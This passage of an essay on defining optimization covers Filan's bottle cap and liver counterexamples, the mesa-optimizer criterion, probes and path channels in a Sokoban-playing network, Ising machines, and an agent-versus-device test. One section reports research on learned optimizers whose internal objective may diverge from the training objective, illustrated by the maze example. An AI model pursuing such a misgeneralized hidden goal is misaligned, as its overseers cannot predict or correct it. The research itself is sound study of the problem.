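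On the same assumptions, the cap of a half-litre bottle scores about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits, one for each molecule. Writing a play of 150,000 letters and spaces can't score more than about 713,000 bits against a baseline of random typing, even if no other text of that length is as good. The assumptions about the water are unrealistic, and the score depends heavily on them. If each of the ten molecules had a 90 percent chance of staying in an open bottle, the cap would score only 1.5 bits.

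Yudkowsky treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence of an optimizer. One of his readers objected that this depends on how well an optimizer would have done. If we know that any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits of optimization, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer is there, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

### The cap and the liver

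In 2018, the AI researcher Daniel Filan published two counterexamples to measures like Yudkowsky's. His later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the two as counterexamples to definitions that compare how well a goal is achieved with and without the system.

One counterexample is the bottle cap. Filan thinks the cap is not an optimizer, because it is a rigid object and the only optimizer involved is whoever designed it to keep water in the bottle. Yet the cap seems to optimize for that, since water stays in a capped bottle much more reliably than in an open one.

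The other is Filan's liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer. If only one in a thousand of the ways a liver might behave would keep him alive and earning, his liver scores about 10 bits as a maximizer of his income, the same as the cap on the ten-molecule bottle. But it seems more accurate to say that the liver clears toxins from the blood, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

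Yudkowsky's essay already contained a reply to the bottle cap example. He recommends describing something as an optimizer only if no better description makes this unnecessary. For example, there is no need to say that a coin "wants" to come up heads if it always comes up heads. Similarly, we can predict what the cap will do by describing it as "a rigid object of this shape". Talk of optimization is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Filan added the liver example because a liver is too complicated for this reply to work.

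The reply also excludes too much. We can predict every step of the square root program, from 1.2 to 1.334 to 1.393, but it is still running gradient descent. Filan made the same point about UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. He wrote that even if he understood a machine running UCB down to the physical level, it would still seem to him to be optimizing. Yudkowsky accepts that his condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could describe a human being as moving parts. This dependence makes the condition a poor test for engineers, who often know exactly how their machines work.

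Some of Filan's readers suggested describing the liver as promoting his health rather than his bank balance. This description is more direct and more compact, because the liver affects his bank balance only through his health. It helps in choosing between the two possible targets, but it doesn't establish that the liver is optimizing for either.

Another reader pointed out that optimizers produced both objects, since a designer made the cap and evolution, which is at least somewhat like an optimizer, made the liver. The reader suggested that a high score shows that a system is "downstream" of an optimizer with the same objective. Filan answered that there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, but that no optimizer of Holiday Inns made the crust. The reader then added the condition that the optimizer must have helped to cause the system. This condition excludes the crust,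 but evolution did cause the liver, and it selected for reproduction, not income.

The working distinction between side effects and steering has a similar weakness, because it counts the bottle cap as steering. To cover MENACE, it includes any system that an earlier process selected for its effects, and a designer selected the cap that way. But MENACE makes different moves in different positions, while the cap does the same thing whatever the water does. A reader of Filan's post proposed that an optimizer needs some awareness of a state, at least two possible actions that affect it, and a connection between the two that tends to improve the objective. With this addition, the cap steers nothing, because it senses nothing and has only one option. The liver steers the chemistry of the blood but not Filan's income, because it responds to the contents of the blood but not to his bank balance.

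Comparing the world with and without a system can also miss a real optimizer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, to whom Filan's later title refers, imagined people who act for their own reasons, though a hidden mechanism would have made them do the same thing if they hadn't chosen to. Suppose a room has a thermostat and an identical backup that takes over if the first one fails. Removing the first thermostat would not change the temperature, so by this comparison it has no effect on the room, even though it is the one controlling the heat.

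### Which part does the optimizing?

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* applies only to whole systems, so we don't need to say what the liver optimizes. The liver is part of a living body, which is a plausible optimizing system because it returns to its normal temperature and blood sugar after many kinds of disturbance. A capped bottle is a poor candidate, because if one of the ten molecules starts outside, the cap keeps it there.

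One reader compared an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and that no human could remove. Both keep the water in, but the superintelligent cap does so in a far wider range of circumstances, including when someone is working against it.

Dovetail does try to find the part responsible, by comparing two states of a system that differ in only one region. If only one of them leads to optimization, this is evidence that the optimizer is in that region. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) explains how this test could work in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and a larger pattern called a glider gun keeps producing them. An experimenter could flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell. The cells whose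 flips ruin glider production show where the gun is.

The cap seems to pass this test, since removing it is a small, local change that lets the water escape. But *Defining optimization* does not count a capped bottle sitting still as an optimizing system, so there is no optimization to attribute to any part of it.

The liver is a harder case. Filan as a whole presumably pursues an income, and damaging his liver would stop him, but so would removing the air from his office. The essay on the Game of Life discusses a similar problem, in which changing some empty cells far from the gun might create a new pattern that flies in and destroys it. The absence of such a pattern is a precondition for the gun to work, but it isn't part of the gun. The test therefore identifies everything in the system that the optimization depends on, and someone still has to separate the optimizer from its preconditions.

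### A search with an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs, not on its effects. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The cap doesn't qualify because it runs no search, although its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

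Joar Skalse co-wrote the paper, and the criterion is close to his optimizer_1. The brute-force SAT solver meets the criterion, but MENACE and the thermostat do not. So it excludes the bottle cap and the liver, but also some systems that steer their surroundings.

The paper is about machine learning, in which a training process adjusts a neural network until it performs well on some objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one the programmers used in training.

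Hubinger defended the internal criterion in an interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. One network may search for ways to meet an objective while another relies on rules of thumb. If their outputs during training are the same, an observer who sees only behaviour can't tell them apart, but they may act very differently in a new situation. Two networks that both search may also have different objectives. In Hubinger's example, programmers train a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then put it in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. The network may go to the exit or to the arrow, and its behaviour in training would have looked the same either way.

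Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, which might make a behavioural definition easier to use. Hubinger replied that when several networks behave equally well, something else, such as a tendency to find simple solutions, has to determine which one training produces. Predicting the result then requires some idea of what the networks look like inside.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system with an internal search will behave as if it had a coherent objective. In a footnote, they say they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behavior.

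A more awkward objection is that the criterion may exclude people. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers and mention an objective function stored in the human brain. But someone who tidies a room doesn't obviously consult a score, and a reader of the paper asked whether humans were a central example under its definition. The answer depends on what "explicitly represented" means. If an objective must be as explicit as the clauses in a SAT solver, people may not qualify, although they were Skalse's first example of an optimizer_2. If it must be as explicit as the goals in a human brain, the criterion is hard to apply, because researchers don't know how the brain represents goals.

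Filan hoped for a definition that would let people tell from a program's source code alone whether it was optimizing. When he later reviewed his post, he knew of no such definition. In any case, a trained network's code reveals little about what the network has learned, which is stored in a large set of numbers. Researchers have to find an implementation map and test it by changing the network's internal values, as Geiger and colleagues did with the matching task.

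### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box that ends up in the wrong corner stays there. The standard levels for testing AI systems have an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network trained to play Sokoban. The network uses the DRC design of Guez and colleagues (2019), with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through the layers three times before each move and carries these numbers over to the next move. It had no built-in search procedure or model of the game, and learned from rewards over 250 million moves. Guez and colleagues found that such networks perform better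 with extra time to compute, which suggests planning but might also result from complicated rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues say that to plan, a network has to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

They looked for the sequences with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted, for each square, which way the next box to leave it would go: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for a square, the probe has a list of 32 weights w_k for each answer k. It calculates the scores

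l_k = w_k · g

by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, and then picks the answer with the highest score. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it can hardly solve the puzzle itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did much better than similar ones that saw only the board, so most of the predictive work must have happened inside the network.

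When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some games, the network formed a route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers kept the network from moving for the first five steps of a game, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later behavior.

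A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally takes the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's internal numbers:

g′ = g + w_never.

At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction leading along it. As a control, they did the same with random weights. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route:

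| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network evidently uses something very like these arrows to choose its moves. The evidence is strongest for the player's route. It is weaker for the box's route in the first layer, where the success rate with random weights also varied considerably from one set to another.

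### From plans to search

A network can follow a plan without searching for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. This definition is close to Hubinger and colleagues' internal criterion. As evidence that the network evaluates plans, Bush and colleagues had mainly offered example games in which it seemed to reject a bad route.

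Taufeeque and colleagues also criticized Bush's interventions for using handmade toy levels. They trained a similar network and tested it on difficult standard levels, using a more precise intervention. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the network's move accordingly in 49.3 percent of cases. Many failures seemed to happen because the new direction would have got the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them, the figure rose to 82.5 percent.

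So the network did have a plan, but they couldn't find evidence of a search. No probe revealed a value that the network assigned to each plan. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm, and found that the network didn't need more time on the levels where A* has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

Four of the same researchers later studied the network in more detail and came to a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that they could see the plan without probes. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, one in each of 32 channels that cover the whole board. In some channels, for example, a high number on a square means that a box will move right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of routes.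 Erasing what these channels remembered from earlier moves lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Erasing the same memory in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing it in a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the rate by 41.3 percent.

The network builds its plans by marking short stretches of route beside the boxes and targets and extending them a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase the part that leads to the obstacle. If a box could go two ways from the same square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes remained active.

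Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They have a good case that it searches, since it develops rival partial routes and has a mechanism for choosing between them. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents its objective. They think the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like values, with targets producing positive numbers and obstacles producing negative ones. But the training reward also subtracts 0.1 for each move, which makes short routes better, and the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

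They regard this as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the reward. Someone who applies the internal criterion strictly could reply that the network has no objective of saving moves. It saves them because of how its routes grow, much as the cap keeps water in because of its shape. On that reading, the only objective the network explicitly represents is getting boxes to targets.

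Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks that they trained independently, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in one that plays a version of Pac-Man. A follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), compared Sokoban networks that carry a memory from move to move with networks that don't, allowing each about the same amount of computation per move. The best network with a memory had four layers and outscored the best one without, which had eight. One would expect this if a plan can grow over several moves, but the comparison measured scores, not plans. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

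### A board inside a computer

The network also does well on criteria based on effects. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network changing its routes when walls appear or disappear during a game. If the boundary goes around the network, the board is part of its environment, and the network is an optimizer_2 with respect to the boxes.

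However, the boxes are simulated. Like the estimate of √2, they exist only in a computer's memory, so they are inside the system if the boundary goes around the whole computer.

Finding a search inside the network shows what kinds of outcome it compares, which can help to predict and control what it does on new boards. For example, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had been trained only on small ones. But the search doesn't show that the network steers anything physical. The network receives only a description of the board and outputs only moves. If someone goes to unplug the computer, the description doesn't change, so the network can't plan around it.

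Even a physical effect that the search reliably causes may be a side effect. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that it circles mostly to gain time for planning. When they made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Each circle also uses electricity and warms the computer. But the training rewarded results on the board, so it would have favoured the circles just as much if they had cooled the computer instead.

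Suppose an engineer marks out a grid on a warehouse floor, uses a camera to translate the scene into the network's format, and sends the network's moves to a robot that pushes crates. The same search now steers physical objects. If a crate slides a square too far, the camera picks up its new position and the network can plan again from there. But the format can't represent stacked crates, so if someone puts one crate on top of another, the network will plan as if there were only one.

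## An Ising machine that solves problems by settling

Some engineers build machines in which a physical quantity, often the energy, is low when the answer is good. The machine settles, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, and someone reads the answer from its final state. Many of these devices are Ising machines, named after the Ising model of magnetism. A digital computer, by contrast, doesn't move to a lower physical energy when the answer in its memory improves.

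The model consists of spins, which are idealized magnets that point either up (+1) or down (−1). Mohseni, McMahon and Byrnes (2022), in *Ising machines*, write its energy as

E = Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i,

where the coupling J_ij sets how strongly spins i and j affect each other, and the field h_i favours one direction for spin i. For three spins at the corners of a triangle, with couplings of 1 and no fields, this becomes

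E = s1s2 + s2s3 + s1s3.

Two spins add −1 to the energy if they point in opposite directions and 1 if they agree.

| States (s1 s2 s3) | Energy | Edges cut |
|---|---|---|
| + + + and − − − | 3 | 0 |
| + + − and − − + | −1 | 2 |
| + − + and − + − | −1 | 2 |
| − + + and + − − | −1 | 2 |

The last column is for the maximum-cut problem, which is to sort the corners of a network into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If a spin's direction shows which group its corner is in, the number of cut edges is (3 − E)/2, so the six states with the lowest energy are exactly the best cuts. No state cuts all three edges, because two of the three corners must share a group.

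Nobody knows a quick method for finding the best cut of every large network. Engineers care about the Ising form because they can translate many other hard problems, including SAT, into it. One standard translation turns a formula with 20 variables and 91 clauses into a problem with 111 spins.

### From encoding to readout

The company D-Wave makes quantum annealers, in which each spin is a superconducting circuit called a qubit. To encode the triangle, the user sets the couplings between three qubits. The processor doesn't start with the energy function E, however. It starts with a simpler one, H0, whose lowest state is an equal quantum mixture of all eight configurations, and gradually replaces it:

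H = (1 − λ)H0 + λE, with λ rising from 0 to 1.

In theory, if the change is slow enough, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state throughout and end in one of the best cuts. How slow the change must be depends on the smallest gap between the lowest and next-lowest energies during the change. The machine then measures each qubit as up or down.

The encoding is sometimes less direct. D-Wave's earlier processors had no loops with an odd number of qubits, so a triangle didn't fit. Users had to represent one corner with two strongly coupled qubits, which made a loop of four.

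Other machines use oscillators, and each spin is the phase of an oscillator, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle. *An Electronic Ising Machine* describes a small version of this kind: *An Electronic Ising Machine* (2025) has one circuit board for the oscillators, another for the couplings, and a microcontroller that reads the result. With the triangle's couplings, each oscillator pushes the others out of step with itself. According to *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026), the phases in such a machine move down the slope of an energy function. Leaving out the signal described below, the function for the triangle is

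F = cos(φ1 − φ2) + cos(φ2 − φ3) + cos(φ1 − φ3),

which equals E if every phase is either 0 or 180 degrees. Left to themselves, the three oscillators would settle 120 degrees apart, where F is −1.5. That is lower than any of the eight states in the table, but it doesn't represent a cut. Engineers therefore add a signal at twice the oscillators' frequency, which leaves each of them with only two stable phases.

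Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-based Ising Chips*, built a chip in which each core has 45 oscillators and 990 adjustable couplings, one for each pair of oscillators. A core takes about 77.5 microseconds to load a problem, settle several times and report the result, and it draws 24 milliwatts. For larger problems, a digital controller has to choose up to 45 spins at a time, hold the rest fixed and send the core a smaller problem. When an ordinary processor acted as the controller for a 750-variable problem, the oscillators sat idle more than 98 percent of the time.

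The largest of the recent machines uses light. Sevenants, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine with single-shot parallel readout of 100,000 spins*, represent each of up to 110,889 spins by a square of light, which is bright for up and dark for down. A camera photographs all the squares at once. A computer then calculates a feedback signal for each spin,

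f_i = αx_i + βΣ J_ij x_j,

where x_i is the spin's measured brightness relative to a midpoint, and α and β are adjustable strengths. A panel that alters reflected light applies the signals, and the camera takes the next picture. In one test, each of 100 squares in a grid had to differ from its neighbours. The picture went from nearly uniform grey to a perfect checkerboard in 17 rounds.

### What the physics minimizes

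The energy function of an oscillator machine need not be the physical energy stored in its circuits. Vadlamani, Xiao and Yablonovitch (2020), in *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization*, argue that most Ising machines minimize the rate at which they turn power into heat. Their examples of optimization in physics include light taking the quickest path between two points, slowly cooled metal approaching its lowest energy, and electric currents distributing themselves so that they waste as little power as possible.

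The last of these is easy to check. Suppose 3 amps must pass through two resistors side by side, one of 1 ohm and one of 2 ohms. 2 amps go through the smaller resistor and 1 amp through the larger, which wastes 2² × 1 + 1² × 2 = 6 watts, the least of any split. An equal split would waste 1.5² × 1 + 1.5² × 2 = 6.75 watts.

The triangle works similarly if the engineer joins each pair of oscillators with crossed wires and resistors. The power lost between two oscillators is then proportional to (s_i + s_j)², which is 0 if they are in opposite phases and 4 if they are in step. The total for the triangle is 6 + 2E, which is 4 for the best cuts and 12 when all three oscillators are in step. The patterns that lose the least power are therefore also the solutions.

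The machine would waste even less power if every voltage fell to zero, so it needs an amplifier to keep the oscillators going. Vadlamani and colleagues show that the strength of this amplification acts as a Lagrange multiplier, a number that mathematicians use to build a constraint into the function they optimize. The constraint here is that each spin must be 1 or −1.

The physical quantity that the machine minimizes may differ slightly from the intended objective. Mohseni and colleagues note that if the oscillators' amplitudes are unequal, the machine tends to minimize the energy for a different set of couplings. If the third oscillator in the triangle swings twice as far as the others, its two couplings count double. The two states in which it opposes both of the others then have an energy of −3, while the other four states that give a best cut stay at −1. The machine now favors one way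 of cutting the triangle, although all the best cuts are equally good in the problem the user entered.

### Soap films and false bottoms

Physical settling is a local process. Vadlamani and colleagues say these machines descend along the steepest route from their current state and may get stuck in a state that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

If someone dips two parallel glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, a film forms that connects the pegs. The film's energy is proportional to its length as seen from above, so its lowest-energy state is the shortest network joining the pegs, known as a Steiner tree. Finding that network is hard for computers. In *P=NP* (2004), Bringsjord and Taylor used the film to argue that problems this hard can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt.

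In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Scott Aaronson describes testing the idea with glass plates, copper rods and a plastic tub. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest tree, but not always, and it failed more often with up to seven. Dipping the same pegs again could produce an entirely different tree. Some films contained triangles, which never occur in a shortest tree, and some left out a peg. Others started in a poor shape and took around ten seconds to improve.

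Four pegs are enough to show how a film gets stuck. If they are at the corners of a rectangle 4 centimetres wide and 3 high, the shortest network has two junctions joined by a horizontal piece and is 4 + 3√3, or about 9.20, centimetres long. A similar network with a vertical piece in the middle is 3 + 4√3, or about 9.93, centimetres long. To get from the longer network to the shorter one, the film would first have to stretch to 10 centimetres, when the two junctions meet in the centre, and nothing pulls it that way. Aaronson compares it to a rock in a mountain crevice, which doesn't roll uphill to reach a deeper valley on the other side.

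In Flint's terms, each of these shapes is a target with its own basin. A film that returns to the 9.93-centimetre network after a small nudge is robust, but it isn't solving the problem.

Sevenants and colleagues found a similar effect in their grid of light. The machine reached the lowest energy with up to 10,000 spins, but with 110,889 it recovered only about 86 percent of that energy, because separate regions had formed checkerboards that didn't line up where they met. Correcting this means shifting a whole boundary, which takes many more rounds than correcting a single square.

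### How engineers judge the machines

Since settling doesn't guarantee the best answer, engineers run a machine many times and record how often it succeeds. On a dense test network with a known best cut, the optical machine reached the lowest-energy state in 84 percent of its runs. On a sparser network with 800 nodes, it never matched the best published cut but reached 99.43 percent of that cut's value.

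A success rate means little without the time that a run takes. The usual measure is the time to solution, the time needed for a 99 percent chance of at least one success:

T = τ × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p),

where τ is the length of a run and p is the probability that it succeeds. If a machine takes a millisecond per run and succeeds 84 percent of the time, T is about 2.5 milliseconds. A machine that succeeds only once in a hundred runs but takes a microsecond for each would need just 0.46 milliseconds, so it is the better solver.

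The performance of the alternatives also matters. Tossing a coin for each corner of the triangle finds a best cut 75 percent of the time. In their 2022 review, Mohseni and colleagues found that digital hardware did best on the common benchmarks.

A D-Wave annealer with error suppression gave a more favourable result for physical settling. In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024) measured how long the annealer and a leading conventional algorithm took to get within a given percentage of the lowest energy, on problems with up to 1,322 spins. For a margin of 1 percent, the annealer's time grew as N^1.69, where N is the number of spins, and the algorithm's as N^1.93. Doubling the number of spins therefore multiplied the annealer's time by about 3.2 and the algorithm's by about 3.8. For smaller margins, the conventional algorithm scaled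 better.

Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, repeated the comparison with a different digital method, which simulates a network of nonlinear oscillators on a graphics processor. This method scaled as well as the annealer or better. *Pushing the Boundary of Quantum Advantage in Hard Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) reports that a digital simulation of quantum annealing also kept up with the annealer, both when it used 2,850 linked copies of the problem and when it ran 50 separate sets of 32 linked copies and took the best result. These results make a general advantage for the annealer doubtful, at least for now.

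Part of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the machine. Munoz Bauza and Lidar counted only the qubits' settling time, between 0.5 and 27 microseconds per run. They left out programming and readout, although reading out one answer can take 200 microseconds. On another class of problems, Pawłowski and colleagues found that the annealer scaled better than their simulation when they counted only its settling time, but not when they included the rest of the runtime. Leaving out readout is reasonable for someone studying the physics of the qubits, but anyone using the machine to solve a problem has to wait for the readout.

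### The same triangle on a digital chip

Simulated annealing imitates slow cooling with arithmetic. The program picks a spin and calculates how much E would change if that spin flipped. It accepts every flip that lowers E. If a flip would raise E by an amount ΔE, the program accepts it with probability

e^(−ΔE/T),

where T is a number that the program gradually reduces. In the triangle, going from a best cut to a state in which all three spins agree raises E by 4. The program accepts this flip 37 percent of the time when T is 4, and less than 2 percent of the time when T is 1. Early on, it can therefore climb out of a false bottom, which a soap film can't.

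*Snowball* (2026) shows such a run on a programmable digital chip, in which E tends to fall as T falls. T is called a temperature and E an energy, but here both are numbers in memory, and the chip doesn't get colder when T goes down. In eight-bit binary, an energy of 3 is 00000011 and an energy of −1 is 11111111. The memory is designed to hold either pattern reliably, so the chip has no physical tendency to move from the first to the second, and does so because the program changes the bits.

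Warming the hardware reveals the difference. Suppose the triangle consists of real magnets at a real temperature T, measured in units that match E. Once they have settled into thermal equilibrium, the probability of finding them in one of the best cuts is

1 / (1 + e^(−4/T)/3).

This is 99.4 percent when T is 1 and 89 percent when T is 4, so heating the magnets makes their answers worse. Heating the digital chip doesn't change its answers until it gets hot enough to make errors.

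The magnets and the chip solve the same formal problem, both by a form of annealing, but only the magnets lower their own energy. Someone who knows only the algorithm can't tell whether the system running it is lowering its own energy. The name doesn't help either, since engineers also apply it to software, as *Probabilistic Computing Optimization of Complex Spin-Glass Topologies* (2025) points out.

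Unlike the labels on Putnam's rock, the labels on the magnets can't reverse the direction of the search. If someone swaps the labels "up" and "down" or uses the magnets to represent a different problem, the same physical arrangements will still have the lowest energy.

Some machines fall between the two. Engineers at Hitachi built a digital chip with 20,000 spins and could lower the voltage of its memory cells so that physical noise caused the random flips. Sevenants and colleagues distinguish their machine from earlier optical ones, which used light only to measure the energy and a conventional program to choose which spin to flip. In theirs, all the spins change together under the feedback, so they think the machine's own dynamics do the optimizing. But the couplings exist only in the computer that calculates the feedback. Their machine is more like the lever with a sensor and a motor than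 like the magnets, because a calculation drives the physical brightness of the squares to its target.

### Does giving off heat count as steering?

The argument that every solver is an optimizer_2 looks stronger here than it did for the SAT computer. When the magnets settle, they lose energy, and much of it becomes heat in their surroundings. This energy loss is part of how the machine finds its answer, because magnets that start at an energy of 3 couldn't settle at −1 without it.

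Even so, the surroundings don't tend towards any particular state. A triangle that starts with an energy of 3 gives off 4 units of energy, while one that starts at −1 may give off none. The spins end up in a best cut both times, but the air around them ends up at different temperatures. If someone warms the air beforehand, the magnets don't bring it back to its earlier temperature, and their answers get worse.

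Measurements on real annealers also distinguish heat exchange from success at the programmed problem. *Thermodynamics of a Quantum Annealer* (Buffoni and Campisi, 2020) describes a D-Wave processor as exchanging heat with its surroundings and work with the fields that control it. In *Quantum annealers as programmable thermal machines*, Pawłowski, Śmierzchalski and colleagues (2026) studied these exchanges by preparing a set of answers, then running the annealing process partly backwards and then forwards again. The energy function is the same at the start and the end, so any change in the processor's energy is a change in the objective the user programmed. The researchers couldn't observe the surroundings directly, but they calculated limits on how much energy had gone in or out.

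In a chain of 300 spins, the processor mostly lost energy when it started from relatively poor answers, which means the answers improved on average. When it started from better answers, it mostly gained energy, so the answers got worse. The surroundings gained energy in both cases, so an observer who measured only the heat leaving the processor couldn't tell whether the answers were improving or getting worse.

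With other settings, the annealer's behaviour was compatible with that of a refrigerator, which pumps heat from a colder place to a warmer one. This is closer to how people control temperature, but a refrigerator in this sense needs no thermostat. The experimenters choose the schedule, and the processor follows it without comparing the temperature of its surroundings with a target.

The oscillators joined by resistors are a harder case. On our working definition, a side effect is a change that doesn't affect what the system selects. Here the heat does affect it, because the system selects the pattern that wastes the least power. If the boundary includes the oscillators but not the resistors, the oscillators steer the heat produced in the resistors, and they are an optimizer_2 in that narrow respect. I think this is right, since a disturbed oscillator will usually return to a pattern that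 wastes little power. But the target is the power lost in the resistors, not the temperature of the room, so the oscillators keep the same pattern if someone turns on a radiator.

The oscillators don't minimize the heat from the whole machine either. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a separate circuit usually controls the amplification, and that the minimization leaves out the power this circuit wastes. The processor that fed problems to Yin and colleagues' chip drew about 22.8 watts, some 950 times as much as the oscillators. When the engineers replaced that processor with purpose-built hardware, total power fell by a factor of about 100, and the oscillators still solved the same problems.

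## A mouse in a grid: tests by behaviour and by cause

If an oscillator machine keeps the same pattern after someone turns on a radiator, the machine probably isn't steering the room's temperature. Several groups of researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into formal tests. They often explain the tests with a mouse that looks for cheese in a small grid, because the mouse has few possible moves and anyone can work out which ones lead to the cheese.

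### The intentional stance

The tests draw on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett thinks we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour.

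*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws give its parabolic path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, includes a network that plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short. Hubinger and colleagues' internal criterion requires a search, so a network that only reacts would fail it, even though there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards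 it.

### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues treat the two stances as competing hypotheses. On one hypothesis, the system is a device, which responds to its inputs by a rule. On the other, it is an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal but sometimes makes mistakes. Let D be the probability that the device hypothesis gives to the observed behaviour, and A the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to it. If the observer considers both hypotheses equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

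P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

The test uses a triangle that an experimenter moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. Described as an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. D is the average over all the rules and A is the average over all the goals, both including versions that make mistakes.

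The table gives the results for five paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of D or A, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
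| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to get there, although 36 would have been enough.

Some results depend on how the researchers defined the hypotheses. The list of possible goals contained only the four balloons, so the test couldn't consider whether the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them. The test assigned a 92 percent probability to the randomly moving triangle being a device, although it followed no rule, because the only options were device and agent. In another run, the triangle switched balloons partway. The device hypothesis predicted this path better until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals, after which the agent hypothesis did much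 better.

The probability that the triangle is an agent can depend heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor towards the red balloon, and the other three balloons are to the left. By the researchers' formulas, A is about 1/44 and D is 1/286, so the probability is 87 percent. With 100 balloons, all but the red one to the left, the same ten steps give an A of about 1/1,100 and a probability of 21 percent.

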